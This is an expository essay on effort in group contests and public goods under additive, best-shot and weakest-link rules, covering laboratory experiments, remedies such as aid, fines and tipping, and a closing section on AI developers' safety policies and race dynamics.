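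The extra effort helps an organiser who wants better entries, but not the members as a whole. In the example, the group that includes the highest stake wins with or without disclosure within groups, but disclosure raises the members' total spending from 4.8 to 6.4. Members also may not reveal their stakes voluntarily, because the one with the higher stake has to do the work and so has a reason to understate it. This problem does not arise in Boosey and colleagues' model, where an outside system discloses the stakes.

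### When a member wants their own side to lose

In the airport contest, residents who would suffer from the airport may sabotage their own region's bid. Baik and Lee also work out when this happens under the additive rule. Suppose that in each of two regions the strongest supporter would gain 6 from winning, the strongest opponent would lose L, and a unit of sabotage cancels a unit of work. Without sabotage, each of these supporters supplies 1.5 units of work and each region wins half the time. The opponent therefore expects to lose L/2 and could avoid this by spending 1.5 to cancel the whole bid, which is worthwhile if L is more than 3.

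Partial sabotage is never the best choice, because each further unit lowers the region's chance of winning by more than the one before. When L is 3 or less, nobody sabotages. When it is 12 or more, the supporters give up and the opponents compete to make their own regions lose, each supplying L/4. Between 3 and 12, neither pattern is an equilibrium and residents cannot settle on fixed efforts. Doubling the effectiveness of sabotage halves both limits.

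The other two rules change how much damage such a member can do. In a weakest-link group, a member who wants to lose can reduce the group's strength to zero by doing nothing. In a best-shot group, doing nothing does no harm as long as someone else makes the effort.

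## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

In most of the experiments below, students play for a few dollars or euros. Each chooses an effort, the experimenter applies an aggregation rule, and everyone is paid according to a formula they all know in advance. The models predict fairly well who exerts effort under the best-shot rule. They predict poorly how much people spend under the additive rule, and they don't determine which of the many possible equilibria a weakest-link group will reach.

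### Weakest-link groups without a rival

The classic experiment on weakest-link groups is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. As Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, describes it, groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Each person earned, in dollars,

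0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort).

Each person earned $1.30 for the round if everyone chose 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A person who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Any common effort from 1 to 7 is a Nash equilibrium, and everyone is best off at 7.

In the first round, 31 per cent of participants chose an effort of 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after each of ten rounds, and choices fell towards 1. *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), adds that participants moved quickly to the best outcome when the experimenters removed the penalty for exceeding the lowest effort. When the penalty returned for five more rounds, effort collapsed again. Other experimenters have found the same decline in groups of 6 to 14 people.

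Pairs who stayed together for the whole experiment reached an effort level of 7. When participants changed partners every round, their efforts showed little or no trend.

The payoff formula may explain why group size matters. Choosing 7 instead of 6 earns 10 cents more if everyone else chooses 7 and 10 cents less if anyone doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. A player with one partner therefore needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the partner will choose 7, while a player in a group with 15 others who decide independently needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of each of them.

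Economists call this doubt about other people's choices strategic uncertainty. In Crawford's model, each player moves some or all of the way towards the number announced after the last round, with some random variation. The lowest of about 15 varied choices is well below the average, so each announcement pulls the next round's choices down. The variation dies out as players learn to predict one another, but by then the group is stuck at a low effort. Crawford compares this with games in which the median effort counts instead of the lowest. In those games, groups of nine settled at their first-round median, as the model implies, because random variation doesn't pull the median down.

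Pairs can also fail to coordinate if cooperation is risky enough. Devetag and Ortmann describe a two-player game by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1992) in which a safe choice always paid 800 points. A risky choice paid 1,000 if the partner also made it and nothing otherwise, so a player had to be 80 per cent sure that the partner would take the risk to prefer it. Participants, who faced a new partner each time, often failed to reach the better outcome. The failures disappeared when both players could send messages beforehand.

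Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that such failures are probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They cite experiments in which groups did better when the best outcome paid more, effort cost less, or people had more rounds and could change their effort in smaller steps. These changes leave a range of Nash equilibria in place, so Nash equilibrium alone can't explain why they help. But their survey also shows that effort reliably falls under the original payoffs, so it is hard to call failure exceptional without knowing which payoffs real groups face.

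### When members take turns

The evidence for the models is stronger when members act one after another. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested all three rules without a rival group. Members' choices strongly confirmed the theory under every rule when they took turns, but only partly confirmed it when they chose simultaneously.

When players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, the game has one sensible outcome rather than several. In a two-player weakest-link game, for example, each player can pay 1, and each receives 2 if both pay. If one player has already paid, the other gains 1 by paying too. The first player can foresee this and pay without much risk. Under the best-shot rule, the first player can hold back and rely on the second, who would rather provide all the effort than get nothing.

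Sheremeta reports that participants in Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot game contributed four times as much as predicted. This figure presumably refers to simultaneous play, since the sequential results fitted the theory. Sheremeta suggests that people overcontributed because the players were all alike, so nobody was the obvious person to contribute.

### When nobody knows how much effort is enough

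Hirshleifer's islanders may not know how high the sea will rise. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, studied this kind of uncertainty with groups of ten students in Vienna. Each student had 20 tokens. The first ten tokens a student contributed cost €0.10 each, and the rest cost €0.50 each. Every contributed token paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, every member lost €15.

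Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to reach the threshold alone. The threshold was either 15 tokens, which everyone knew, or an unknown number from 10 to 20, with each number equally likely. Under the additive rule, the group's total had to reach either a known threshold of 150 tokens or an unknown one from 100 to 200. Students first played one round without communication or feedback. The experimenters then reshuffled the groups, and each student announced a non-binding pledge before choosing again. One of the two rounds counted for payment.

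The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | Known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link | Unknown | 2% | 15% |
| Additive | Known | 30% | 60% |
| Additive | Unknown | 37% | 50% |

Uncertainty about the threshold reduced groups' chances of success most under the weakest-link rule, even when it was slight. With pledges and a threshold somewhere from 14 to 16, weakest-link groups had an average chance of 46 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for additive groups with an equally narrow range.

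The theory predicted the opposite. When an additive group doesn't know the threshold, one more token raises its chance of success by about one percentage point. The contributor gains €0.15 from this, plus the usual €0.05, but any token after the tenth costs €0.50. The only equilibrium in which everyone contributes the same amount is therefore zero. In a weakest-link group where everyone contributes 15, a member who drops to 14 saves €0.50 but lowers the chance of success by 1/11, an expected loss of €1.36. Every common contribution from 10 to 20 is thus an equilibrium.

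Weakest-link groups failed because a small minority of members contributed little or nothing. Average contributions hardly changed when the threshold became unknown, but 5 per cent of members then contributed nothing. If each member has a 5 per cent chance of contributing nothing, 40 per cent of groups of ten will include at least one such member. In the experiment, 40 per cent of the groups had a member who contributed fewer than 10 tokens, which made failure certain. In an additive group, the other members could partly make up the shortfall.

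The result for additive groups is less secure. Carlsson and colleagues followed the design of Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), who had found that an unknown threshold cut additive groups' success from 80 to 7 per cent. *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* also reports that uncertainty about a threshold generally reduced the provision of a public good. Carlsson and colleagues think their result differed because their students mostly kept their pledges, whereas participants in a 2014 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg contributed only about half of what they had promised. Those participants had played five practice rounds, which may have taught them not to trust one another.

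### All three rules in a contest

Sheremeta tested the three rules in ratio contests between two groups of three. In each group, one strong member had a stake of 60 and two weak members had stakes of 30. The participants were 108 Purdue University undergraduates, with 36 playing under each rule. They played 30 rounds between identical groups and 30 between unequal ones.

Each round, the computer formed new groups, reassigned the roles, and gave each player 60 francs, worth $1.20, to spend or keep. Five rounds of each set counted for payment. The students earned $21 on average for about 70 minutes.

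The table shows average efforts in contests between identical groups. The predictions assume that only the strong members exert effort under the best-shot rule and that weakest-link groups reach their best equilibrium.

| Rule | Strong member: predicted | Strong member: observed | Each weak member: predicted | Each weak member: observed | Group strength: predicted | Group strength: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
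| Additive | 15 | 18.9 | 0 | 10.8 | 15 | 40.5 |
| Best-shot | 15 | 15.2 | 0 | 4.7 | 15 | 19.9 |
| Weakest-link | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 4.8 |

The additive prediction fails by the widest margin. Groups were 2.7 times as strong as predicted. The weak members, who were predicted to contribute nothing, chose an effort above zero about 70 per cent of the time and supplied more than half of the total effort. They earned only 28 per cent of their equilibrium payoff, while the strong members earned 74 per cent of theirs.

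Both groups spent so much that, at the average efforts, each member's best choice was to contribute nothing. Against a rival at 40.5, a strong member acting alone would raise the group's strength only to 8.8, and the two weak members already supplied 21.6. A weak member who stopped contributing would have lowered the group's chance of winning from 50 to 42 per cent, but would have kept 12.7 francs instead of 4.2.

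Under the best-shot rule, most weak members did free-ride, with only 28 per cent of their choices above zero, and the strong member made the highest effort in about three quarters of groups. Participants didn't settle on the perverse equilibria, in which a weak member contributes and the strong member free-rides. Sheremeta thinks the unequal stakes made the strong member the obvious choice to contribute. The equilibrium in which the strong member contributes also gives everyone the same expected payoff of 15. Even so, strong members contributed nothing 26 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent under the additive rule.

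Sheremeta reads the weakest-link results as agreeing with the best equilibrium, because average effort was close to that equilibrium's 7.5. But the lowest effort in a group averaged 4.8, so about a third of the group's total effort of 21.6 added nothing to its strength. Nearly half of all efforts differed from the lowest in the group, and the most common choices were around 5, which is one of the worse Nash equilibria. Members' efforts grew closer together over the 30 rounds. The results therefore give more support to the prediction that members will match one another's efforts than to the prediction that they will do so at the best level.

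### Unequal groups

In the other 30 rounds, the manager's group with stakes of 90, 15 and 15 competed against a group with stakes of 60, 30 and 30. The table shows how often the first group won.

| Rule | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 60% | 41% |
| Best-shot | 60% | 56% |
| Weakest-link | 33% | 42% |

Under the additive rule, the predicted favourite lost more often than it won. Its strong member contributed 25.0 on average, compared with 19.1 for the rival's, but its weak members contributed only 7.2 each, compared with 12.0 for the rival's. Giving the manager a larger bonus therefore did not help, even though additive contests are where it should have had the clearest advantage over a more equal division.

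The figure of 41 per cent probably overstates the reversal. The two groups' average strengths were 39.5 and 43.1, which would give the first group about a 48 per cent chance of winning. There were only 180 contests of this type, so luck in the draws may account for some of the difference between 41 and 48 per cent. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 41 and the predicted 60 per cent.

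Under the weakest-link rule, the strong member, who had a stake of 90, contributed 7.5 on average. The lowest effort in the group averaged 4.0, so almost half of the strong member's effort was wasted. Sheremeta suggests that strong members were trying to get the others to contribute more. The two weak members did contribute 5.6 each, more than the predicted 3.3.

### Does a rival raise the lowest effort?

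Effort in Sheremeta's weakest-link groups did not fall to zero, and he suggests that competition between groups may help people coordinate. His experiment can't show this by itself, because every group had a rival, and his groups of three were much smaller than the groups of 14 to 16 in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment.

Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) made a more direct comparison in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*. Two groups of seven played the game with efforts from 1 to 7. Members of the group with the higher minimum earned the amounts in the original payoff table, members of the other group earned nothing, and everyone earned half if the groups tied. In the control conditions, the two groups played separately, and some groups learned the other group's lowest effort. Sheremeta reports that competition made groups more efficient than in the original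 game.

The payoffs explain part of that improvement. If everyone in both groups chooses 1 and there is no competition, a group that moves together to 2 raises each member's payoff from $0.70 to $0.80, while a member who moves alone loses 10 cents. With competition, the same joint move breaks the tie and raises each payoff from $0.35 to $0.80, while a member who moves alone loses only 5 cents. Everyone choosing 1 is still an equilibrium, but a member now gains on average from moving if the chance that all six others will move is above 10 per cent, instead of 50 per cent.

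A higher minimum doesn't necessarily make participants better off. If both groups reached 7 and tied, each member would earn $0.65, less than the $0.70 for choosing 1 in the game without a rival. Better coordination within groups can also reduce efficiency. Carlsson and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Cason and others in which communication within two competing groups had this effect.

### Why do people spend so much?

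Sheremeta notes that Abbink, Brandts, Herrmann and Orzen (2010) also found overspending in an additive contest similar to his, with groups spending about four times the equilibrium amount. Risk aversion can't explain the overspending, because risk-averse people should spend less, and 76 per cent of Sheremeta's participants were risk-averse in a separate test. A dislike of inequality doesn't explain it either, since everyone would have had the same expected payoff in equilibrium.

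People may enjoy winning for its own sake, which would raise their stakes above the prize money. But if everyone enjoyed it equally, the strong member would still have the highest stake and contribute all the effort. Enjoyment would explain the weak members' contributions only if they valued it about 30 francs more than the strong member does.

Sheremeta's preferred explanation is group identity, meaning that participants think of themselves as members of a team and try to do what is best for it. If each group acted as a single player with a stake of 120, its strength under the additive rule would be 30, compared with the 40.5 he observed. Group identity could therefore account for much of the excess.

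The same reasoning works less well for the other two rules. Maximising the team's combined payoff would produce a strength of 30 under the best-shot rule and 10 under the weakest-link rule, but the observed strengths were only 19.9 and 4.8. To explain all three results, group identity would have to be stronger, or work differently, under the additive rule. Sheremeta points out that every contribution counts under that rule, which may make people feel more like a team. His experiment doesn't test this explanation against the alternatives.

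People may also have spent freely because the experimenter had given them the money. At least some of the excess seems to come from inexperience, since strong members in the additive contests spent significantly more than predicted in the first 15 rounds but not in the last 15.

### From students to firms and states

The amount of overspending is probably the result least likely to hold outside the laboratory. Each weak member in Sheremeta's additive contests contributed about 22 cents' worth of effort per round, and only one round in six counted for payment, so this generosity cost a student almost nothing. A firm that spent 2.7 times what its own interests justified would have to answer to its owners, and a government would have to find the money elsewhere in its budget.

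Sheremeta's participants also met a new set of strangers every round, so they could not earn trust or punish a teammate. Firms and states often deal with the same partners for years. This makes them more like the fixed pairs who reached the best outcome in van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to expect them to coordinate better than students do.

Other differences between the experiments and real contests make the results look too optimistic. Participants usually knew the payoffs and learned the lowest effort or the group's strength after every round. A group of firms or states may not learn its lowest effort until something goes wrong, and a serious failure may leave it no chance to improve.

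Larger weakest-link groups are more likely to include a member who contributes nothing, whether the members are students or organisations. But the experiments can't show how common such members are among firms or states.

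## How can a group raise the effort of its weakest member?

A member may hold a group back because it lacks the resources to do more, gains too little from success, or doubts that the others will do their part. Each cause needs a different remedy. If a member only needs reassurance about the others, a subsidy is wasted. Reassurance won't help a member who would hold back even if everyone else were certain to work. Most of the numbers below come from applying published formulas to new examples.

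### Members who lack the means

Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*, ask whether a rich country should give a poor one money or pay for protection there directly. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, solve a simple version of this problem and test it in the laboratory. In their model, two countries first decide how much aid to give, and then each divides its wealth between private consumption and protection. The lower of the two protection levels determines how well both countries are protected.

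In the tested version, each country is willing to spend up to two thirds of its wealth on protection if the other matches it. Suppose the rich country has 8 and the poor one has 2. Without aid, the poor country stops at 1.33, so the rich one stops there too. If the rich country gives away 2, both can reach 2.67. This makes the rich country better off, although it pays for both the gift and more protection at home.

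Each further unit of protection costs the rich country 2.5 units of wealth. It spends one at home and 1.5 on aid, because the poor country keeps a third of any gift for private consumption. At that price, the rich country gains from giving only until the poor country has 40 per cent of their combined wealth. A poor country that starts below that share has less reason to save, because each extra unit of its own wealth reduces the aid it receives by 0.6 units.

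Giving protection instead of money usually leads to the same result, since the poor country responds by spending less of its own wealth on protection. The exception is when the poor country has less than about 14 per cent of the combined wealth. If the rich country has 9 units of wealth and the poor one has 1, the rich country does best by providing all the protection for both countries. Protection then rises to 3, compared with 2.67 if it gave money, and the rich country is better off. The poor country would slightly prefer the money.

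Vicary and Sandler find that transferring money can be better for both countries if they are equally efficient at providing protection. Reviewing this research in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, Caparrós and Finus (2016) note that the gains from transfers are larger if the recipient can provide protection more cheaply than the donor.

Lei and colleagues paired students in New Zealand for 30 rounds, with one student in each pair playing the rich country and the other the poor one. The researchers chose the wealth levels so that both kinds of aid should have produced the same protection. The table shows the average for the last 20 rounds, along with the best equilibrium without aid, calculated from the students' payoff tables.

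| Wealth of the two players | Best equilibrium without aid | Predicted with aid | Observed with money | Observed with aid in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2 | 3 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 1 | 3 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

Aid in kind worked better when the gap in wealth was large, mainly because it left both players, especially the poor one, consuming less. Aid in money worked better when the gap was small, because players then wasted less on protection that their partner didn't match.

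The rich players clearly benefited only when the gap was large. They earned about 24 when they gave money and 26 when they gave aid in kind, compared with 19 in the best equilibrium without aid. When the gap was small, they earned 22 to 24, less than the 25 they could have earned without giving aid. This comparison may understate the benefit of aid, since students without aid might not have reached their best equilibrium either.

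Lei and colleagues treat the fight against AIDS as a weakest-link problem, because poor countries' limited resources restrict what the rest of the world can achieve. According to the OECD figures they cite, the United States gave about $793 million a year to fight HIV/AIDS between 2000 and 2002, the United Kingdom $337 million and Japan $161 million. These payments fit the prediction that rich members will support poor ones out of self-interest, but charity or diplomacy could also explain them.

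### Members with too little at stake

Suppose that two members with stakes of 6 and 2 follow the weakest-link rule against a rival whose strength is fixed at 1. The laggard, whose stake is 2, will supply at most 0.41, so the group wins 29 per cent of the time. The members' combined payoff is highest when both supply 1 and win half the time. Moving to that level would raise the keen member's payoff by 0.66 and lower the laggard's by 0.17. Both are therefore better off if the keen member pays the laggard any amount between those two figures to supply 1.

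Caparrós and Finus study agreements of this kind among any number of countries. The members of an agreement choose their efforts to maximise their combined payoff, and the agreement lasts only if no member would do better by leaving. Agreements among unequal members fail without payments, but well-designed payments can sustain even an agreement that includes every country. Each member first receives what it would get by leaving, and the members then divide the remaining gain according to their bargaining power.

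A laggard with strong bargaining power could therefore demand almost 0.66 for a sacrifice of 0.17. Payments also give members a reason to understate their stakes, because a member who would have done its part anyway can pretend to be a laggard. If several members can each block success, each has an incentive to sign last.

A court or regulator can raise a laggard's stake with a fine instead of a payment. Varian shows that, under the additive rule, the fine for a failure should fall on the member that can supply effort at the lowest cost, which economists of law call the least-cost avoider. The fine should equal the other members' losses, so that this member acts as if the whole group's stake were its own.

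Under the weakest-link rule, making one member compensate the others for every loss can weaken the group. Suppose the laggard in the example has to pay the keen member 6 whenever the group loses. The laggard then has a strong reason to work, but the keen member gets 6 whether the group wins or loses, so the keen member stops working and the group's strength falls to zero.

Varian's solution is a negligence rule. The court sets a standard of care, and a member pays for the other's losses only if its own effort was below that standard. If the standard is 1, the laggard supplies 1 to avoid liability. The keen member then gets no compensation, so it has a reason to supply 1 as well. Other equilibria remain, but Varian argues that the legal standard gives members an obvious level to expect of one another. The laggard is worse off under the rule, because its payoff falls from 0.17 to zero.

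A fine that the state keeps would not compensate the keen member, but it could be set too high. A fine of 2 for each failure is enough to make the laggard willing to supply an effort of 1. A fine of 6, equal to the keen member's loss, would make possible an equilibrium at an effort of 1.45, where the members' combined payoff before fines is lower than at 1.

### Members who doubt one another

A member who would match the others but expects them to do little needs evidence that they will work. Having members act in turn can provide it, as in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment. Varian shows that two members who do this under the weakest-link rule always reach their best equilibrium. Taking turns does not change how much the laggard is willing to supply, so in the example with stakes of 6 and 2, the group would still stop at 0.41.

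A single visible leader may not be enough in a large group. In van Huyck and colleagues' groups of 16, a member had to be 95.5 per cent sure that each of the 15 others would choose 7 before choosing 7 over 6. If a leader had visibly chosen 7 first, the member would still have had to be 95.2 per cent sure of each of the other 14. Croson, Fatas and Neugebauer, in *Conditional cooperation in two public goods games*, found that participants in a weakest-link game match the lowest contribution of the others. A leader's example will therefore achieve little unless it also leads the least willing members to contribute more.

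Public promises from every member address the doubt more directly. In Carlsson and colleagues' experiment, even non-binding pledges greatly helped weakest-link groups when members knew what level was needed.

Helping one member can also encourage the others. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, study groups whose members know only their own costs. They find that everybody benefits if even one member's costs are likely to be lower. The others can then expect more from that member, which gives them more reason to work.

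Arce M. and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, show how an institution can help when the lowest contribution matters most but higher ones also count. In one example, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each has a payoff of 4. But if one country cut back to 1, it would get 4.5, so this isn't an equilibrium. In the Nash equilibria where each country makes a definite choice, one contributes 1 and gets a payoff of 1, while the other contributes nothing and gets 3.

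The institution picks one of three plans at random: both countries contribute 2, or one contributes 2 and the other 1, in either order. It tells each country only its own part. A country told to contribute 1 knows that the other will contribute 2, and does best by complying. A country told to contribute 2 would cut back to 1 if it knew that the other would contribute 2, but it doesn't know whether the other has been told 1 or 2. The countries' average payoff is 3.67, higher than either gets in those Nash equilibria.

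The incentive to comply is weak, however. A country told to contribute 2 expects a payoff of 3.25 whether it contributes 2, 1 or nothing, so the smallest extra cost would lead it to disobey. Under the exact weakest-link rule, the institution wouldn't need to hide anything. It could announce any level that all members are willing to match, and nobody would gain by departing from it alone.

### Minimum standards and exclusion

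In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal argue that insurance and liability may not lead private firms to protect themselves efficiently. They conclude that governments may have to use regulation or taxes, or that firms may need a coordinating body such as an industry association. If members comply, a minimum standard can overcome both a member's low stake and its doubt that others will do their part. But the standard adds little if it only requires what members would do anyway. For example, the Helsinki Protocol required countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980 levels, but Arce M. and Sandler report that, on average, countries had already made two thirds of that cut before the treaty was drawn up.

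To enforce a stricter standard, the group must inspect its members' effort. If the standard is 1 in the example with stakes of 6 and 2, the laggard gains 0.17 by secretly supplying only 0.41. A penalty of 0.34 is enough to deter this if inspectors catch half of all violations, but the penalty must be 3.4 if they catch only one in 20. An unenforced standard can be worse than none. If the keen member trusts it and supplies 1 while the laggard cheats, the keen member's payoff is 0.76, compared with 1.34 if both had openly supplied 0.41.

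The bombing that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 is an example of misplaced trust. According to *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), terrorists checked in the bag containing the bomb in Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. The bag changed planes in Frankfurt and London, but neither airport inspected it, because staff at each assumed it had been inspected in Malta. *In a networked world, no longer controlling our own destinies* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2010) compares this with the bombs that terrorists loaded onto cargo flights in Yemen in 2010, again at an obscure airport.

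The other members of a group can also protect themselves from the weakest member instead of trying to raise its effort. Heal and Kunreuther report that El Al was for years the only airline to inspect bags transferred from other airlines. An inner dyke serves the same purpose in Brooks's version of Anarchia. If each length of dyke costs 10, A can enclose their half of the island for 30, while a dyke around the whole coast costs 40. Shutting B out is therefore better for the two together if protecting B's land is worth less than 10.

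Expelling a member helps only if the others no longer depend on that member's effort. In the earlier group with three keen members and a laggard, removing the laggard would raise the chance of winning from 2.4 to 24.5 per cent, slightly more than the 20 per cent that a subsidy achieves. But if the laggard guards a section of the common wall, someone else has to take over that section.

### Persuading a few members to bring in the rest

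In the airline model, screening is worth more to an airline when others also screen. Persuading a few airlines can therefore bring in the rest, which Heal and Kunreuther call **tipping**. In their example, an explosion would cost each of three airlines 1,000. Screening costs the first two airlines 85 each and the third 200. The third poses the most danger to the others, with a 30 per cent chance of passing a bomb to each of them if it doesn't screen.

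Screening is worth only 63 to each of the first two airlines if no other airline screens, but it is worth 90 once the third does, so both follow. When all three screen, the expected cost falls from 433 to 85 for each of the first two and from 352 to 200 for the third. At the start, however, screening is worth only 162 to the third airline, so someone has to offer it another 38, which the first two could easily afford.

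Members may also follow one at a time. If screening cost the second airline 95, it would wait until the first airline had followed the third. Screening would then be worth 100 to the second airline, so it would screen too.

Heal and Kunreuther claim that the smallest set of members that can tip a group is also the cheapest to persuade, and repeat the claim in *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007). Their proof shows only that the cheapest set contains no unnecessary members. For example, if screening cost the first two airlines 75 each and the third 195, persuading the third alone would tip the group at a cost of 33. Persuading the first two would also tip it, but would cost only 12 each, or 24 in total. A regulator should therefore compare the cost of persuading each set as well as its size.

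Tipping can occur only if protection by some members makes protection more worthwhile for others. In the airline model, this happens because a plane can be destroyed only once. If losses from separate bombs added up, screening would be worth the same to an airline whatever the others did. Heal and Kunreuther add that deliberate attackers can make tipping easier, since they are more likely to target airlines that still don't screen. In an exact weakest-link group, however, a member whose own stake is too low won't raise its effort no matter how much the others do, so it needs a payment or a penalty.

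### The same remedies under other rules

A remedy that helps a weakest-link group can fail or do harm under other aggregation rules. The table uses the earlier example of a group whose members have stakes of 6 and 2, facing a rival with a fixed strength of 1. Unless stated otherwise, it shows the group's strength in the best equilibrium.

| Remedy | Weakest-link | Additive | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
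| None | 0.41 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| The keen member pays half the laggard's costs | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45, or 1 if only the laggard works |
| Each member must supply at least 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.45, with the laggard's effort wasted |

Under the additive rule, the subsidy has no effect because the keen member still has the most reason to work. Under the best-shot rule, it can weaken the group, because once the laggard is willing to supply an effort of 1, the keen member may leave the work to the laggard.

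The order in which members act also affects the group's total effort. Suppose two members with stakes of 6 and 4 face the same rival under the additive rule. If the member with 6 moves first, it supplies nothing and the other supplies 1, so the group's total is 1 instead of the 1.45 it would reach if both moved at once. Varian therefore recommends that the member with less reason to work go first.

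As Varian shows, adding members tends to strengthen an additive group and weaken a weakest-link group, because the highest stake tends to rise and the lowest tends to fall. For example, if each member's stake is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12, the average highest stake rises from 8 in a pair to 11 in a group of 11, while the average lowest stake falls from 4 to 1. A weakest-link group therefore has more reason to be selective about new members.

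Tipping can't work where one member's success makes another's effort less useful. Suppose two firms can each do research that has an even chance of making a discovery worth 100 to both. Research is worth 50 to a firm if the other does none, but only 25 if the other does it too. If research costs 40, persuading one firm to do it removes the other's reason to do it. Heal and Kunreuther make the same point about vaccines that protect completely, because each person who gets vaccinated lowers the risk to those who haven't.

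Arce M. and Sandler find that having everyone contribute can be wasteful when the highest contributions matter most. In their example with three countries, the combined payoff is 22 if two contribute fully and the third contributes nothing, but 21 if all three contribute fully. When low contributions matter most, the combined payoff is highest, at 28.5, if all three contribute fully. It falls to 26 if one contributes only half as much.

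## Does the least careful AI developer set the risk for everyone?

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic used a form of the weakest-link argument to explain why it was withdrawing a safety promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, the least protected companies would dictate how fast AI advanced, while more careful ones could no longer contribute research on making it safe. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

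If the weakest-link rule holds, so that the least protected AI system sets the risk for everyone, a careful developer that pauses alone leaves the risk unchanged, because its system was never the weakest. A lone pause makes the world less safe only if the careful developer would have done something useful by staying in the race, such as safety research that others adopt. It also matters whether the careless developers are fast enough to take the lead.

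### What Anthropic changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 drops that promise and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most capable models, security strong enough to resist theft by leading states is now only a recommendation for the industry. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them, and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

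Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, repeats the argument almost word for word. An appendix sets out when the company would still delay a highly capable model, meaning roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic would delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. It would also delay if its own safeguards fell short and it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could contain the risk. If a careless competitor is close behind, neither condition holds, so the policy does not commit Anthropic to a delay. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update on its policy page that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

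### How critics replied

Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, agree in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the collective problem is real, and add that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

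Williams and Freund also think the weakest-link argument leaves out how a pause by a leading developer would have affected others. The pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have pushed governments and other companies to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but carries on won't have the same effect. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.

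Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, calls this a pledge the company would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse.

Others doubt that careless developers would take the lead so easily. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. Chinese developers train on the output of American models and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. However, the estimate is about developers who follow the leaders, so it is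 less reassuring about a careless rival already at the frontier.

### A race in which the loosest developer sets the risk

The economist Mattias Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) models developers who compete for a prize while the weakest-link rule applies to safety. Each developer chooses a number x, and a higher x means fewer restrictions on its technology, so the weakest link is the developer with the highest x.

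Somewhere on the scale there is a danger point that nobody knows in advance. If any developer's x reaches it, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The chance of this is F(x), where x is the highest level that any developer has chosen. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete in a contest in which developer i wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α).

N is the number of developers, and α (alpha) measures how decisive the contest is. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary ratio contest. When α is large, even a slight advantage almost guarantees victory.

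Each developer gets −1 in a catastrophe, its stake π if it wins, and 0 if it loses safely. A developer with a stake of 0.1 fears catastrophe ten times as much as it values winning. Its expected payoff is

(1 − F) × (chance of winning) × π − F.

No developer wants to be more careful than the least careful one. A developer whose x is below the highest can loosen its restrictions to that level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk. In any equilibrium without random choices, all developers therefore choose the same x, even if some fear catastrophe far more than others.

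Once all developers are equally careful, one that tightens its safety standards alone only becomes less likely to win. One that loosens them alone raises both its chance of winning and the risk to everyone, and the developer with the highest stake has the most reason to do so. A common level of care is therefore an equilibrium only if that developer doesn't want to loosen further. Because each developer wants the prize for itself, the one with the most to gain holds the others back, whereas in the weakest-link groups of earlier sections it was the member with the least to gain.

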